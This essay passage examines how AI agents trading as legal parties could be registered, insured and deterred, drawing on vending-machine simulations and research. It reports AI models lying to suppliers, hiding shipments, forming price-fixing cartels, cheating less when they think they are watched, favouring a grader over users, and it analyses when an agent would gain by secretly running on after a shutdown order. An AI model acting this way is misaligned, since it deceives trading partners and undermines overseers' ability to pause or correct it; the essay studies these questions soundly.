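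If nobody can change names, players can cooperate almost all the time by refusing to cooperate with anyone who cheated in the previous round. If players can change names freely, a cheat can come back as a newcomer. Threatening to end all cooperation after a single act of cheating would let one malicious player, or one person who pressed the wrong key, ruin the market for everybody. It works better for established players to exploit newcomers some of the time, and for newcomers to accept this. Players who have been through it then have a reason to keep their names. If a proportion α of the players leaves each round, the average payoff falls from 1 to about 1 − α/(2 − α), which is 0.95 when α is 10%. Friedman and Resnick show that in a large population where people occasionally make mistakes, no other arrangement does significantly better.

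A single fee for each new name can't suit everyone, though it looks less wasteful because somebody receives the money. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, money matters a hundred times less to rich players than to poor ones, and 10% of players leave each round. A rich player gains 1 extra point by cheating, so the fee must be about 100 to make cheating pointless. A poor player would lose 100 points by paying it, but can expect to earn only about 10 before leaving. A fee high enough to deter rich cheats would therefore keep out poor players, honest or not. Similarly, a fee that seemed trivial to a company running thousands of agents could shut out a workshop with one.

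Friedman and Resnick prefer a free name that each person can get only once in any given market. An intermediary checks who is applying and signs the name without seeing it, a bit like signing the outside of a sealed envelope that has carbon paper inside. Buyers can then see that the seller has only one trusted name, but even the intermediary doesn't know which seller has which name. (It might guess from the timing if the seller starts using the name immediately.)

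This works only if the intermediary can tell whether an applicant has applied before. It can check people's passports and look companies up in registers. For the purchasing agent, it would again have to choose among the six candidates, and a copy that the factory's server started this morning could count as a new applicant or an old one. The intermediary could avoid the problem by issuing one name to the manufacturer and requiring all its agents to trade under it. If the bracket copy then cheated a supplier, the steel, paint and packaging copies would lose their good reputation too, so the manufacturer would have a reason to watch all four.

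## What would make a separate party accountable to those it deals with?

A manufacturer has reason to watch its purchasing agents because it must pay for what they order. Suppose an AI agent instead trades as a party in its own right. A businesswoman sets it up with $100,000 and takes the profits, but the law treats the debts as the agent's own, so she owes its creditors nothing. The agent buys brackets from factories and sells them to a company that builds warehouse shelving. One batch contains the wrong steel, and the shelves collapse.

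The shelving company now has to find the party that sold it the brackets, learn what went wrong, get paid, and stop the agent from selling more of the same steel. If a manufacturer had been behind the agent, the company could have pursued all of this after the collapse, because a court can order a manufacturer to produce its files, pay from all its assets, and switch off its software. If the agent is a separate party, nobody has those duties unless the law imposed them before the agent began to trade.

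### Finding the party

The agent itself would be legally responsible for its debts here, but its access keys don't show that. To be able to sue it, the shelving company needs a register that lists the agent's legal name, an address where court papers count as delivered, the holder of its fund and the company whose computers it runs on. Leibo and colleagues point out that companies already have registrations, designated agents and headquarters for this purpose.

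The government, or a body that it supervises, would have to keep the register, because an owner who kept it might delete the agent's entry when someone made a claim. The agent would also have to be registered before it caused harm, since there may be nobody left who can register it afterwards. Leibo and colleagues, for example, imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and is still running years after its owner's death. Blycha and colleagues argue that organisations should admit only registered agents to their systems, which would give owners a reason to register them in time.

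### Learning what happened

The factory may have forged its steel certificate, the agent may have ignored a warning in it, or the owner may have told the agent to buy the cheapest steel available. To know which of these happened, the shelving company needs a record made at the time. The agent's explanation months later may be unreliable, and the copy of the agent that placed the order may no longer exist.

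A tamper-evident log makes it hard to alter the record without anyone noticing. Each entry includes a fingerprint of the entry before it, like the fingerprints that secure chips record for programs. If somebody changes entry 50, its fingerprint no longer matches the one in entry 51. They could hide this by recomputing the fingerprints in every later entry, so the agent sends its latest fingerprint to an outside custodian every hour. A rewritten log would not match the fingerprints the custodian holds.

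The custodian doesn't need to read the log, which would be full of trade secrets, but it should hold an encrypted copy in escrow in case the agent's server disappears. The log can't prove that the agent recorded everything, or that what it recorded was true. Regulators would have to decide in advance what the log must contain, such as the agent's instructions, the documents it read and the version of the model it was using.

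### Getting paid and stopping the agent

A judgment against the agent is worth only what the shelving company can collect. A bank or an insurer therefore has to hold or promise money before the agent starts trading. No insurer will cover a loss that has already happened, and an owner who isn't liable for the agent's debts has no reason to add to the fund once there is a claim on it. The main reason to make the fund a legal requirement is to protect people like a warehouse worker who was under the shelves, who had no dealings with the agent and so no chance to demand a deposit, as a careful customer might have done before buying.

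To stop the agent, the registry would have to suspend its registration and the company that hosts the software would have to shut it down. Blycha and colleagues propose a form of suspension, a "legal kill switch" that ends an agent's authority to act. A suspended agent could still sell to customers who don't check the register, though, and a host can shut down only what it runs, so an agent that had copied itself could carry on elsewhere. Blycha and colleagues cite research that Anthropic published in October 2026, which suggests that AI models may be able to copy themselves without access to a data centre. The owner would therefore have to agree at the start where the agent may run, and give each host the power to stop it.

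A court or regulator should give the order, because a host would lose a paying customer and a competitor might make a false complaint. If the host wipes the agent before the custodian has secured the records and the bank has frozen the fund, the shelving company may lose its evidence and its money.

### Why a party with little to lose takes too little care

The fund pays victims, but it should also give the owner a reason to prevent the harm. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that a bad batch of steel will cause a $1,000,000 collapse. The owner could cut that chance to 4% by paying a laboratory $50,000 a year, out of her own pocket, to test the steel. Testing would lower the expected harm (the chance of a loss multiplied by its size) from $100,000 a year to $40,000. It is worth doing because it prevents $60,000 of expected harm a year for $50,000.

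But the owner can lose only the $100,000 in the fund. Testing would reduce her own expected loss from $10,000 to $4,000, saving her only $6,000, so she skips it.

Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Shavell (1986) explains in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that someone with assets of $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000. In his model, people with very few assets take no care to avoid causing harm, and people with more to lose take more care.

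Testing reduces the owner's chance of losing the amount she has at stake by six percentage points, so on average it saves her 6% of that amount. The tests cost $50,000, which is 6% of about $833,000. If she has less than that at stake, she won't pay for them.

The source of the $50,000 makes a small difference, which Shavell leaves out of his model for simplicity. If it came out of the fund, less would be left for victims after a collapse. Without tests, the owner would expect to lose 0.10 × S. With tests, she would lose $50,000 for certain and have a 4% chance of losing the rest of the fund. The two expected losses are equal when S is $800,000.

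The legal rule makes a bigger difference. These calculations assume strict liability, under which the agent pays for any collapse its brackets cause. Under a negligence rule, it would pay only if it had failed to take proper care. If courts accepted the tests as proper care, testing would remove the owner's whole 10% risk, and a stake of $500,000 would be enough to make testing worthwhile. But the court would have to know whether anyone had tested the steel, so a negligence rule depends on good records.

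Having little to lose also encourages people to start businesses that shouldn't exist. Suppose the bracket business earned only $30,000 a year. Even with testing, it would cost $90,000 in tests and expected harm, so society would be better off without it. The owner would still run it, without tests, because she expects to lose only $10,000. Shavell's own example is an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

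Some economists have used "judgment-proof" for defendants who can't be found as well as for those who can't pay. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, distinguish the two problems, and the bracket business shows why the difference matters. Suppose victims could find the agent only half the time. Even if the fund held the full $1,000,000, testing would save the owner only $30,000, so she would skip it. A larger fund wouldn't help, because courts ordinarily award no more than the loss. She would test only if the register made the agent easier to find.

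### Capital, bonds, insurance and owners

Assuming that victims can find the agent, the law could change the owner's decision in several ways.

| Arrangement | What the owner saves by testing | Does she test? |
|---|---|---|
| A $100,000 fund and nothing else | $6,000 | No |
| Minimum capital or a bond of $850,000 | $51,000 | Yes, just |
| Compulsory insurance for $1,000,000, with a lower premium if she tests | $60,000 | Yes |
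| Compulsory insurance for $1,000,000, with the same premium either way | Nothing | No |
| Owner liable for the whole loss and able to pay it | $60,000 | Yes |

A minimum capital rule is simple, but it excludes some owners whose business is worth having. An owner who could easily afford the tests and the expected harm might not have $850,000. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, proves that the best minimum is always lower than the full harm. A trader who can pay for almost all of a loss already has almost the right incentives, so excluding her does more harm than good. A fund that was full on the day of registration may also be empty two years later, unless somebody checks the balance and prevents the owner from withdrawing money.

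A posted bond prevents this. The owner deposits the money with a bank or a court, which releases it only to successful claimants, or to her once the agent has closed and the time for claims has passed. She can't use the money for anything else in the meantime, so if she could have earned five percentage points more by investing it, an $850,000 bond costs her $42,500 a year, almost as much as the tests. A bond is also a fixed sum, so paying the first victim could leave nothing for the second.

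Insurance requires much less money in advance. A fair premium for full cover would be $100,000 a year without tests and $40,000 with them. The law would probably have to compel the owner to buy it, since nine-tenths of her premium would cover losses that she would never have had to pay. If the insurer reduced her premium for testing, she would test. If the insurer couldn't tell whether she tested, she would pay the same premium either way and lose even the $6,000 incentive to test that she had without insurance. More people would then be harmed, although they would be sure of payment. Shavell therefore concludes that compulsory insurance may be worse than a capital requirement when insurers can't observe how careful people are.

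An insurer can ask for a laboratory certificate more easily than it can judge how carefully an agent chooses its suppliers, particularly if the underlying model changes every few months. According to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026), the startup Harbor hopes to solve this by monitoring every agent that a company runs. It also plans to stop harmful actions in advance and insure the remaining risk with its own money.

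The law could also make the owner liable for whatever the fund can't pay. Shavell thinks that extending liability to another person reduces risk if that person has assets and can control what the injurer does. The businesswoman may meet both conditions, but a small investor who bought a share of the profits may meet neither. Full liability for owners would also leave the agent barely separate from them. Arbel and colleagues would keep ordinary limited liability for people who own companies run by AI systems, unless evidence emerges against it, because ordinary companies are the closest comparison.

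*From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) takes the opposite view. It argues that company law already struggles with owners who take risks at other people's expense, that giving AI a liability shield like a company's would make the problem worse, and that people could hide behind "synthetic fronts". Courts can set aside a company's shield if someone has used it for fraud or injustice. But the businesswoman hasn't deceived anyone. She has started a business with a small fund, which companies can generally do. Whether her agent should have the same freedom depends largely on how much harm agents do compared with small companies, and there is little evidence on that yet.

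A regulator could avoid these calculations by ordering the owner to test the steel. Shavell points out that this works only if the regulator knows what to require, and that an owner who follows the rules still doesn't pay for the harm that remains. The shelving company could also insure itself. It would then be compensated, but the owner would have no more reason to test than before.

### Do insurers cover AI agents?

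Compulsory insurance works only if insurers will sell it. Until recently, ordinary business policies covered many losses involving AI because they didn't exclude them. Lyons (2026) reports in *Arising Out of AI?* that this "silent" cover is ending. In January 2026, ISO, which drafts the standard forms that most American general liability insurers base their policies on, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Jergler (2026) describes three of them in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI. Another applies to bodily injury and property damage under the part of a policy that covers products and completed work, so an insurer using it might not have to cover the collapsed shelves if a language model had chosen the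 steel.

In August there were 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force, and no state-licensed insurer offered a product to replace the missing cover (Rosanes, 2026, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*). Replacements have begun to appear, including a policy for small firms, launched in November, that covers losses standard policies leave out (Rosanes, 2026, *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*). John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, wants a more nuanced approach than broad exclusions, which he thinks could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

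Cyber insurers have been more accommodating. Most are clarifying how their existing policies apply to AI instead of excluding it, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). Armilla AI, Munich Re and AXA XL also sell specific cover for problems such as false output and poor performance. But insurers have few past claims for setting prices. They also disagree about whether an expensive decision by an agent that works as designed is a cyber loss. Some may decide it isn't, because nobody has broken into anything. The order for 10,000 brackets could be such a case.

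Insurance for devices is also appearing. In *Tokio Marine launches humanoid robot coverage*, O’Hanlon (2026) reports on what the insurer and its broker call Britain's first household policy for humanoid robots.

These products are for businesses and households that use AI. An agent with no business behind it would need a policy in its own name. Insurers are still working out how to price coverage for the agents of established companies.

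Insurers are particularly worried about many losses at once. Lyons gives the example of a badly calibrated AI inspection system that passes an entire defective production run, causing thousands of identical claims. Claims Journal reports that some in the industry are discussing exclusions for cases where a single model fails at many organisations at the same time.

If 1,000 agents each have a 4% chance of causing a $1,000,000 loss in a year, and the losses are independent, an insurer can expect about 40 losses and will very rarely see more than 60. It can charge each agent a little over $40,000 and be fairly confident of having enough. But if all 1,000 agents run on the same model, there might instead be a 4% chance in a given year that one defect makes all of them fail. The average cost is still $40 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $1 billion in a bad one. If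 the bad year came first, the insurer would need 25 years of premiums it hadn't yet collected.

### Many small agents, one shared model

Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank models AI personhood as a grant of a separate pool of assets and limited liability, in a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026). He asks when this is compatible with efficient care, the level of care that minimises the total cost of precautions and harm.

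AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so an owner can divide one business among many of them. Suppose the law requires an agent to have $100,000 of capital for each customer it supplies. An owner with ten customers could run one agent with $1,000,000, and a customer whose shelves collapsed could normally collect in full. Or she could run ten agents with $100,000 each. The total capital would be the same, but each customer could collect only a tenth of its loss, and testing the steel for that customer would again be worth only $6,000 to the owner. If she had to put two customers with each agent, the figure would rise to only $12,000. Zucca finds that such splitting makes capital requirements for each entity ineffective, and that even entities of a few units keep most of the liability shield. The law could require every agent to hold $850,000, however little business it did, but that would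 again exclude small traders.

Many entities may also run on the same model, so one defect can affect all of them. Pooling the risk then fails, as it did for the insurer, and the model developer's precautions matter most. Zucca argues that under current liability rules, the developer bears only a small fraction of the harm that the model's defects cause.

He compares this to a securitisation, in which a lender bundles its loans together and sells investors the right to the repayments. A lender that passes on all the losses has little reason to check whether its borrowers can pay. The developer is like the lender, and the victims are like investors with senior claims, which are paid first. But unlike investors, who can offer less for a risky bundle of loans, a warehouse worker can't charge for the risk of standing under the shelves.

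Securitisation rules make the lender keep at least 5% of the risk. Zucca concludes that a developer would have to keep nearly all of the loss that the model's users can't pay. To see why 5% would be too little, suppose a defect causes $1,000,000 of harm through each of 1,000 agents, and each agent has $100,000. The total harm is $1 billion, of which the agents can pay $100 million. A developer that owed 5% of the remaining $900 million would owe $45 million. If it could spend $5 million a year on checks that cut the annual chance of the defect from 2% to 1%, the checks would prevent $10 million of expected harm but save the developer only $450,000. If it owed the whole $900 million, they would save it $9 million, and it would have good reason to pay for them. (Zucca acknowledges that the 5% rule has a different purpose, and uses it to show how far existing practice is from what he recommends.)

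If outsiders can't observe a developer's safety work, Zucca would make the developer bear the full harm, including the part that the agents could pay. Presumably this is because owners would pay the developer more for a safer model, to protect their own capital, but only if they can see that it is safer.

Zucca also warns against borrowing capital rules from insurance, because he finds that such rules can give firms almost no reward for preventing rare, shared failures. Under the 99.5% rule, an insurer must hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. Suppose the chance of the shared defect is 0.4% a year, or one in 250. A firm with no other risks could meet the standard while holding nothing against that defect, because the rule doesn't cover losses that rare. Cutting the chance to 0.1% would prevent $3 million of expected harm a year in the example of 1,000 agents, but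 the firm's capital requirement would stay the same.

He still thinks limited liability for AI entities could work, on three conditions. The law would have to combine the liabilities of all entities under common control, so that the owner's ten agents paid their victims as if they were one. Developers would have to be liable for harm from defects in their models and hold capital to pay for it. Regulators would have to judge capital rules by the incentives they create, as well as by whether they keep firms solvent.

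Each condition would be hard to put into practice. To combine the liabilities of ten agents, a court has to know that one person controls them, so the register would have to list controllers as well as agents. An owner could still register some agents in her friends' names, and an agent that has outlived its owner may have no controller to list. Courts would also have to decide what counts as a defect in a model. The agent may have bought bad steel because the model misread a certificate, or because the owner told it to find the lowest price and ask no questions. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, may earn nothing from an agent and have no way to switch it off. If they owed whatever it couldn't pay, some would probably stop publishing their models.

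## Would the prospect of loss change what an AI agent does?

The shelving company can collect from the agent's fund without anyone knowing how the agent makes decisions, because the bank pays out the money. But the threat of losing the fund can prevent the purchase of bad steel only if someone or something takes it into account when choosing a supplier. The owner might, since people generally respond to losing money. It is less clear whether the software would, and hardly anyone has tested this directly.

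### Why an agent might have something to lose

Arbel and colleagues think the prospect of loss would change what an AI agent does. They base this on what they call the resource constraint thesis, that an AI agent needs resources to pursue its goal, whatever the goal is. An agent that restocks a warehouse needs money for stock, and one that looks for new drugs needs laboratory time. Both need computing power to run. Extra computing power also allows longer reasoning, more memory and more copies working at once, so an agent can nearly always use more of it. Arbel and colleagues count legal permissions as resources too, such as a licence to operate heavy machinery. Anyone who can take these resources away can make the agent's goal harder to reach.

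Researchers who study AI risk have long expected AI systems with very different goals to seek money and computing power, because these are useful for almost any goal. They usually treat this as a danger, but Arbel and colleagues argue that it also gives the law leverage over these systems.

On this view, the agent that sells brackets might be more careful than its owner. Suppose a supplier offers steel that is $20,000 cheaper but adds five percentage points to the chance of a collapse that would empty the $100,000 fund. The owner could start another agent with a new fund, so the cheap steel adds only $5,000 to her expected loss, and she would buy it. But the agent can't trade without the fund. If it would otherwise earn another $500,000, it has $600,000 at stake. The cheap steel then adds $30,000 to its expected loss, so it should buy the more expensive steel. The agent has this reason to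 be more careful only if its goal is to grow its own account. If its goal is to make the owner rich, it would buy the cheap steel too.

Arbel and colleagues require only that a penalty actually gets in the way of the agent's goal and that the agent learns of it. The agent doesn't have to respect the law. Their online simulation lets readers change the payoffs and watch language models change their choices. This is some evidence that models can follow incentives spelled out for them, but weaker evidence about how an agent would behave if it had to notice the incentive itself while handling a thousand orders.

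### A record worth keeping

An AI agent might also have a reputation to lose. Wulf Kaal, a law professor at the University of St. Thomas in Minnesota, asks what happens once an agent has earned a reputation, leaving aside whether agents should have legal rights. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Kaal on Legal Rights for Intelligent Agents* (2026), the risk of losing its reputation can discourage an agent from misconduct, but only under certain conditions.

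Suppose the bracket seller's clean record will bring in an extra $10,000, because buyers pay more to a seller they trust. The seller could make $2,000 now by shipping substandard brackets, with a 50% chance that somebody finds out and the registry deletes the record. Cheating would then cost the seller $5,000 on average, which is more than the $2,000 it would gain.

Kaal warns that this incentive weakens if the agent might lose its record through a mistake or because someone would benefit from destroying it. If there is a 70% chance that the record will disappear however the agent behaves, an honest agent can expect only $3,000 from it. Cheating puts only half of that, $1,500, at risk, so the agent does better to take the $2,000. Kaal therefore thinks it matters who can stop a record from being wrongfully destroyed.

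He makes a similar argument about switching an agent off temporarily. Suppose a regulator orders the bracket seller to stop for a week while it inspects the steel. If the agent complies, it loses $1,000 of sales but keeps its $10,000 record. If it secretly carries on from another server, it keeps the sales but has a 50% chance of losing the record, for an expected value of about $6,000. Complying is better, as long as the agent's business can wait a week and it keeps what it needs to start again.

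An indefinite pause can reverse the incentive to comply. A record the agent will never use again is worth nothing to it, so it gains nothing by complying but still gains about $6,000 by resisting. The reason to resist grows with the value of the record. A regulator who wanted agents to accept pauses would need to make it credible that most pauses end, which is hard to do if the inspection finds something that justifies a permanent ban.

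A bad reputation also hurts a seller only if customers check it. In Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market where AI agents shop for customers and other agents sell for businesses, the shopping agents strongly favoured the first offer they received. Answering quickly gave a seller 10 to 30 times the advantage that offering better quality did. If real purchasing agents bought brackets this way, a seller could lose its good reputation without losing many sales.

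### Does software have to fear a fine?

Arbel and colleagues say they use words like "want" only to describe behaviour. This is their reply to an objection many people will have, that the argument treats software as if it were human. Blycha and colleagues have a similar doubt about punishing software. For Arbel and colleagues, an agent pursues a goal if it reliably acts in complicated ways that bring some result about, and that is enough to predict that it will switch methods when the one it is using becomes expensive. They give the example of *E. coli* bacteria, which predictably swim towards nutrients and away from toxins, whatever they may or may not feel.

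This seems right about fear, but the agent still has to connect a fine to the conduct that caused it. That is harder than reacting to a toxin on contact, as a bacterium does, because the fine arrives months later, usually as a letter.

Training already does something like this for models. During reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's attempts at a task, and the numbers in the model are adjusted to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied the effects using versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a single training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader favoured one behaviour and that its users or developers wanted another. The later versions more often did what they had been taught the grader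 favoured.

Training can produce a model that acts on its beliefs about what will be rewarded, even against the wishes of the people it works for, which gives some support to the idea that a model could also act on beliefs about penalties. But Højmark and colleagues did not test fines, and a fine works differently. A low score in training changes the model itself, while a court that takes $50,000 from an agent's account does not, so the fine can affect the agent's conduct only if the agent knows about it and takes it into account. A model that has learned to please whoever is scoring it might also treat a court as another grader and focus on appearing honest.

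### The shopkeeper that kept giving discounts

A second objection is that current AI systems may have no stable goals for a penalty to obstruct. Arbel and colleagues themselves trace an agent's goals to its training data, two kinds of training reward, instructions from the provider and the user, and its surroundings, and describe these as vague and full of conflicts. Threatening an agent's funds will do little if the agent does not consistently act to keep them.

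Anthropic's *Project Vend* gives this objection some support. In early 2025, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs let a Claude model, nicknamed Claudius, run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claudius chose the stock, set prices, emailed suppliers and used the company's chat system to talk to customers, who were Anthropic employees. It kept notes because its working memory could not hold the shop's full history.

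Claudius lost money. It turned down an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, gave things away, and bought a large batch of metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. When an employee questioned offering a 25% staff discount in a shop where nearly all the customers were staff, Claudius agreed and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

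Deterrence works only if a loss affects the agent's later decisions, and in this experiment Claudius's losses often didn't. Anthropic suspected that the model's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to agree to requests. It also found that memory was a serious problem, since an agent can't learn from a loss it has forgotten. Given these other possible explanations, the experiment doesn't show that Claudius was indifferent to losing money.

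On 31 March, Claudius described a conversation with an imaginary woman named Sarah at Andon Labs. When a real employee pointed out that she did not exist, it threatened to find another restocking service, then claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in *The Simpsons*. The next morning it promised to deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When staff reminded it that it was a language model, it tried to send several emails to the security team. It then noticed that it was April Fool's Day and recorded in its notes an imaginary meeting at which security had explained that the whole thing was a joke. After that, it recovered.

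Anthropic does not know what caused this and warns against drawing broad conclusions from a single case. The case still illustrates how hard such an agent would be to deter. While Claudius was acting as a man in a blazer, it was wrong about what it could do and might have been equally wrong about what it could lose.

A second report, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), describes how the shop did with newer models and better tools. By the end, it had few loss-making weeks. Anthropic had also tried adding pressure from above through a second AI agent, Seymour Cash, which acted as chief executive, set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Cash approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused, and it tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which also lost the shop money. Anthropic thinks the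 business may have recovered in spite of Cash. Making Claudius follow a procedure that checked prices and delivery times before it quoted them helped more, as did showing it what it had paid for each item.

Claudius and Cash also agreed to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. An employee then told them that American law has banned such contracts since 1958. Cash cancelled the deal, although nobody had fined it or threatened to, so the problem, at least in that case, was that the agents hadn't known the law.

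Arbel and colleagues reply that agents with unstable goals will go broke. They expect that businesses whose agents squander money will run out of computing power, users will learn which models manage money well, and developers will build better ones. In an early example, according to Futurism, an AI shopkeeper in a newspaper's office started with $1,000, bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and went broke.

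Selection like this could work even if no agent ever responded to a threat. However, somebody has to pay for the failures, possibly suppliers who shipped on credit. Selection also favours whatever makes money, including cheating that nobody catches.

Stable goals would not settle who should face the penalty either. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) draws on experiments in which autonomous agents persisted with goals and formed new strategies, but still concludes that the law should attribute the agents' conduct to human principals.

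### Profit when lying is free

Newer models are much better at holding on to money. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. It finds suppliers, haggles by email, restocks the machine and deals with complaints. Some suppliers try to cheat it, and others go out of business. The run ends early if the model fails to pay a $2 daily fee for more than ten days in a row. Under its instructions, only the balance at the end of the year counts.

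Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports average final balances of $15,515 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, $14,428 for its cheaper GPT-6 Sol, $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5. The earlier Grok 4.3 averaged $35. The best models can evidently pursue a high balance consistently for a simulated year, which weakens the claim that no AI agent has goals stable enough for a fine to influence its behavior.

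The same tests show what some of these models do when there is no penalty for dishonesty. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it at the time, or if its reasoning shows that it made the number up. Opus 5.5 once cut the prices it had really paid by about 21% and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged those lower prices. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that nobody had billed it for. Grok 4.7 wrote a policy of hiding duplicate shipments into its own notes. Yet GPT-6 Astra, which Andon Labs had never caught lying, made the most money.

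When several models run machines at the same location, they can also email each other. In other business simulations, Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its games. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time.

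No court had fined Opus 5.5 in the meantime. The comparison is imperfect because the models faced different rivals, but it suggests that changing the model can greatly alter conduct without any change in the penalties. A developer might therefore prevent more cartels than a court could, although Opus 5.5 still lied to suppliers and refused refunds.

A model that cared only about its balance would treat a fine as a cost. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda and told another supplier that it was paying $1.00. If the lie persuaded that supplier to match $1.00 on 1,000 sodas, the model would save $350. With a 10% chance of getting caught, a $500 fine would cost it $50 on average, so lying would still be profitable. The fine would have to be more than $3,500 to make lying unprofitable.

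### Good behaviour under observation

Those sums assume that the agent can't change its chance of getting caught. People who work on AI safety worry about a much more capable agent that obeys the law for years, then breaks it once it is powerful enough to get away with doing so. They call this a treacherous turn. Giving such an agent a fund could help it acquire that power.

Arbel and colleagues reply that if agents can hold money lawfully, more of it will be where courts can see and take it. They add that agents that can achieve their goals by trading have less reason to break the rules. They also argue that if many agents profit from a legal order, they have a reason to help defend it against an agent that attacks it.

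These replies probably reduce the temptation, but they don't help with the case that worries people most, an agent that could gain more by breaking away than it would ever earn by trading. *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, a short version of the argument on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, acknowledges that the law can't sanction an anonymous swarm of copies as it can an agent whose money and computing power belong to a registered company. An agent planning to defect would presumably try to become such a swarm first.

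Some evidence suggests that models behave better when they think someone is watching. In an informal experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into cheating. It cheated in 34% of attempts, but in 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line had little effect on the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it.

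This fits the idea that a capable agent obeys while it expects scrutiny. It also fits deterrence, since inspectors rely on people behaving better when an inspection is likely. But the added line did not threaten Fable 5.2 with a loss, and the model may have taken it as a hint about what its developers wanted. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

Awareness of testing also makes the trading simulations harder to interpret. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report, Fable 5.2 came only twelfth on Vending-Bench 2. The model suspected it was being tested and recalled details of the paper describing the benchmark. When a supplier went bankrupt, it took this for a trap. It placed only small orders, so it missed wholesale prices. If a model thinks the money is imaginary, its reaction to losing the money is weak evidence of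 how it would react to a real fine.

The problem goes beyond vending machines. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, 43% of the transcripts in Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, contained signs that the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. For three earlier models, the figure was between 32% and 36%. As cheema complains, the published results don't show whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

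### Whose money is it?

One way around this is to use real money. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, released in December 2026, AI models think up their own businesses and try to make a profit from real customers. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that three leading models started five businesses each. Every business had $1,000, a bank account, a debit card and a website, and no human was allowed to help.

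All 15 lost money. A business selling same-day funeral programmes made two sales and lost $503, and one called Santa Picked Up made four sales and lost $177. GPT-6.2 Astra had the smallest average loss, $89 per business. It sold nothing and spent $65 per business on advertising. New businesses often lose money in their first three days, so these results are weak evidence of the models' ability. But they suggest that penalties could have a side effect. An agent that gives losses more weight than gains can protect itself by doing almost nothing, which would not help a manufacturer waiting for brackets.

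The money came from Andon Labs. Perhaps the most practical objection is that someone else usually pays an agent's fine. Arbel and colleagues admit in a footnote that if an agent's goals differ from its owner's, the owner may take all the profits and wind the business up. The bracket seller's owner could withdraw its earnings every month, or she could refill its account after each fine so that the agent never went short. Either way, the law deters her rather than the agent, and if she has little at stake, the problem of the judgment-proof owner returns.

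They reply that a sensible owner might pay a successful agent a sort of salary by letting it spend some of the money on its own goals. The agent would then have something to protect. But owners would have to finance projects that they don't share and may not understand, and few seem likely to agree when an unpaid agent would do the same work.

A simpler reply is that an agent can guard money it doesn't own. If it is told to increase the owner's balance, a fine on the owner counts against that goal, just as a loss does in Vending-Bench. That could make the agent careful, as long as the owner tells it about the fine and doesn't tell it to ignore the risk. Deterrence then depends on the owner's instructions, so the law needs her cooperation or some way to put pressure on her.

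### An experiment with a fine in it

Few published experiments directly test whether the prospect of loss changes what an AI agent does. Vending-Bench ends a bankrupt agent's run, but it doesn't fine agents for lying. Project Vend let an agent lose money, but not as a penalty for breaking a rule. Experiments in which an agent forfeits a deposit or a reputation score for misconduct seem to be very rare, even though companies already sell insurance against what agents do.

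A useful experiment would separate the effect of a penalty from the effect of being told the rules. Some agents would trade with no rule against lying to suppliers. Others would be told that lying was forbidden but carried no penalty. Two further groups would face a 10% chance of detection, with a fine of $500 in one and $5,000 in the other. If a typical lie saved $350, an agent that maximized only its balance would keep lying in every group except the last. If lying stopped as soon as the agents were told the rule, as the onion deal did, the fines would add very little. If lying continued even at $5,000, the case for fining agents would look weak.

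The experimenters could then tell some agents that their owner would refill the account after any fine, and let others earn a record that buyers could see. They would also have to keep the agents from realising they are being tested, which is getting harder, or run the market with real money. Vending-Bench already has suppliers, refunds and a year of trading, so they would mainly need to add the court.

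## Can a company give an AI agent a legal name of its own?

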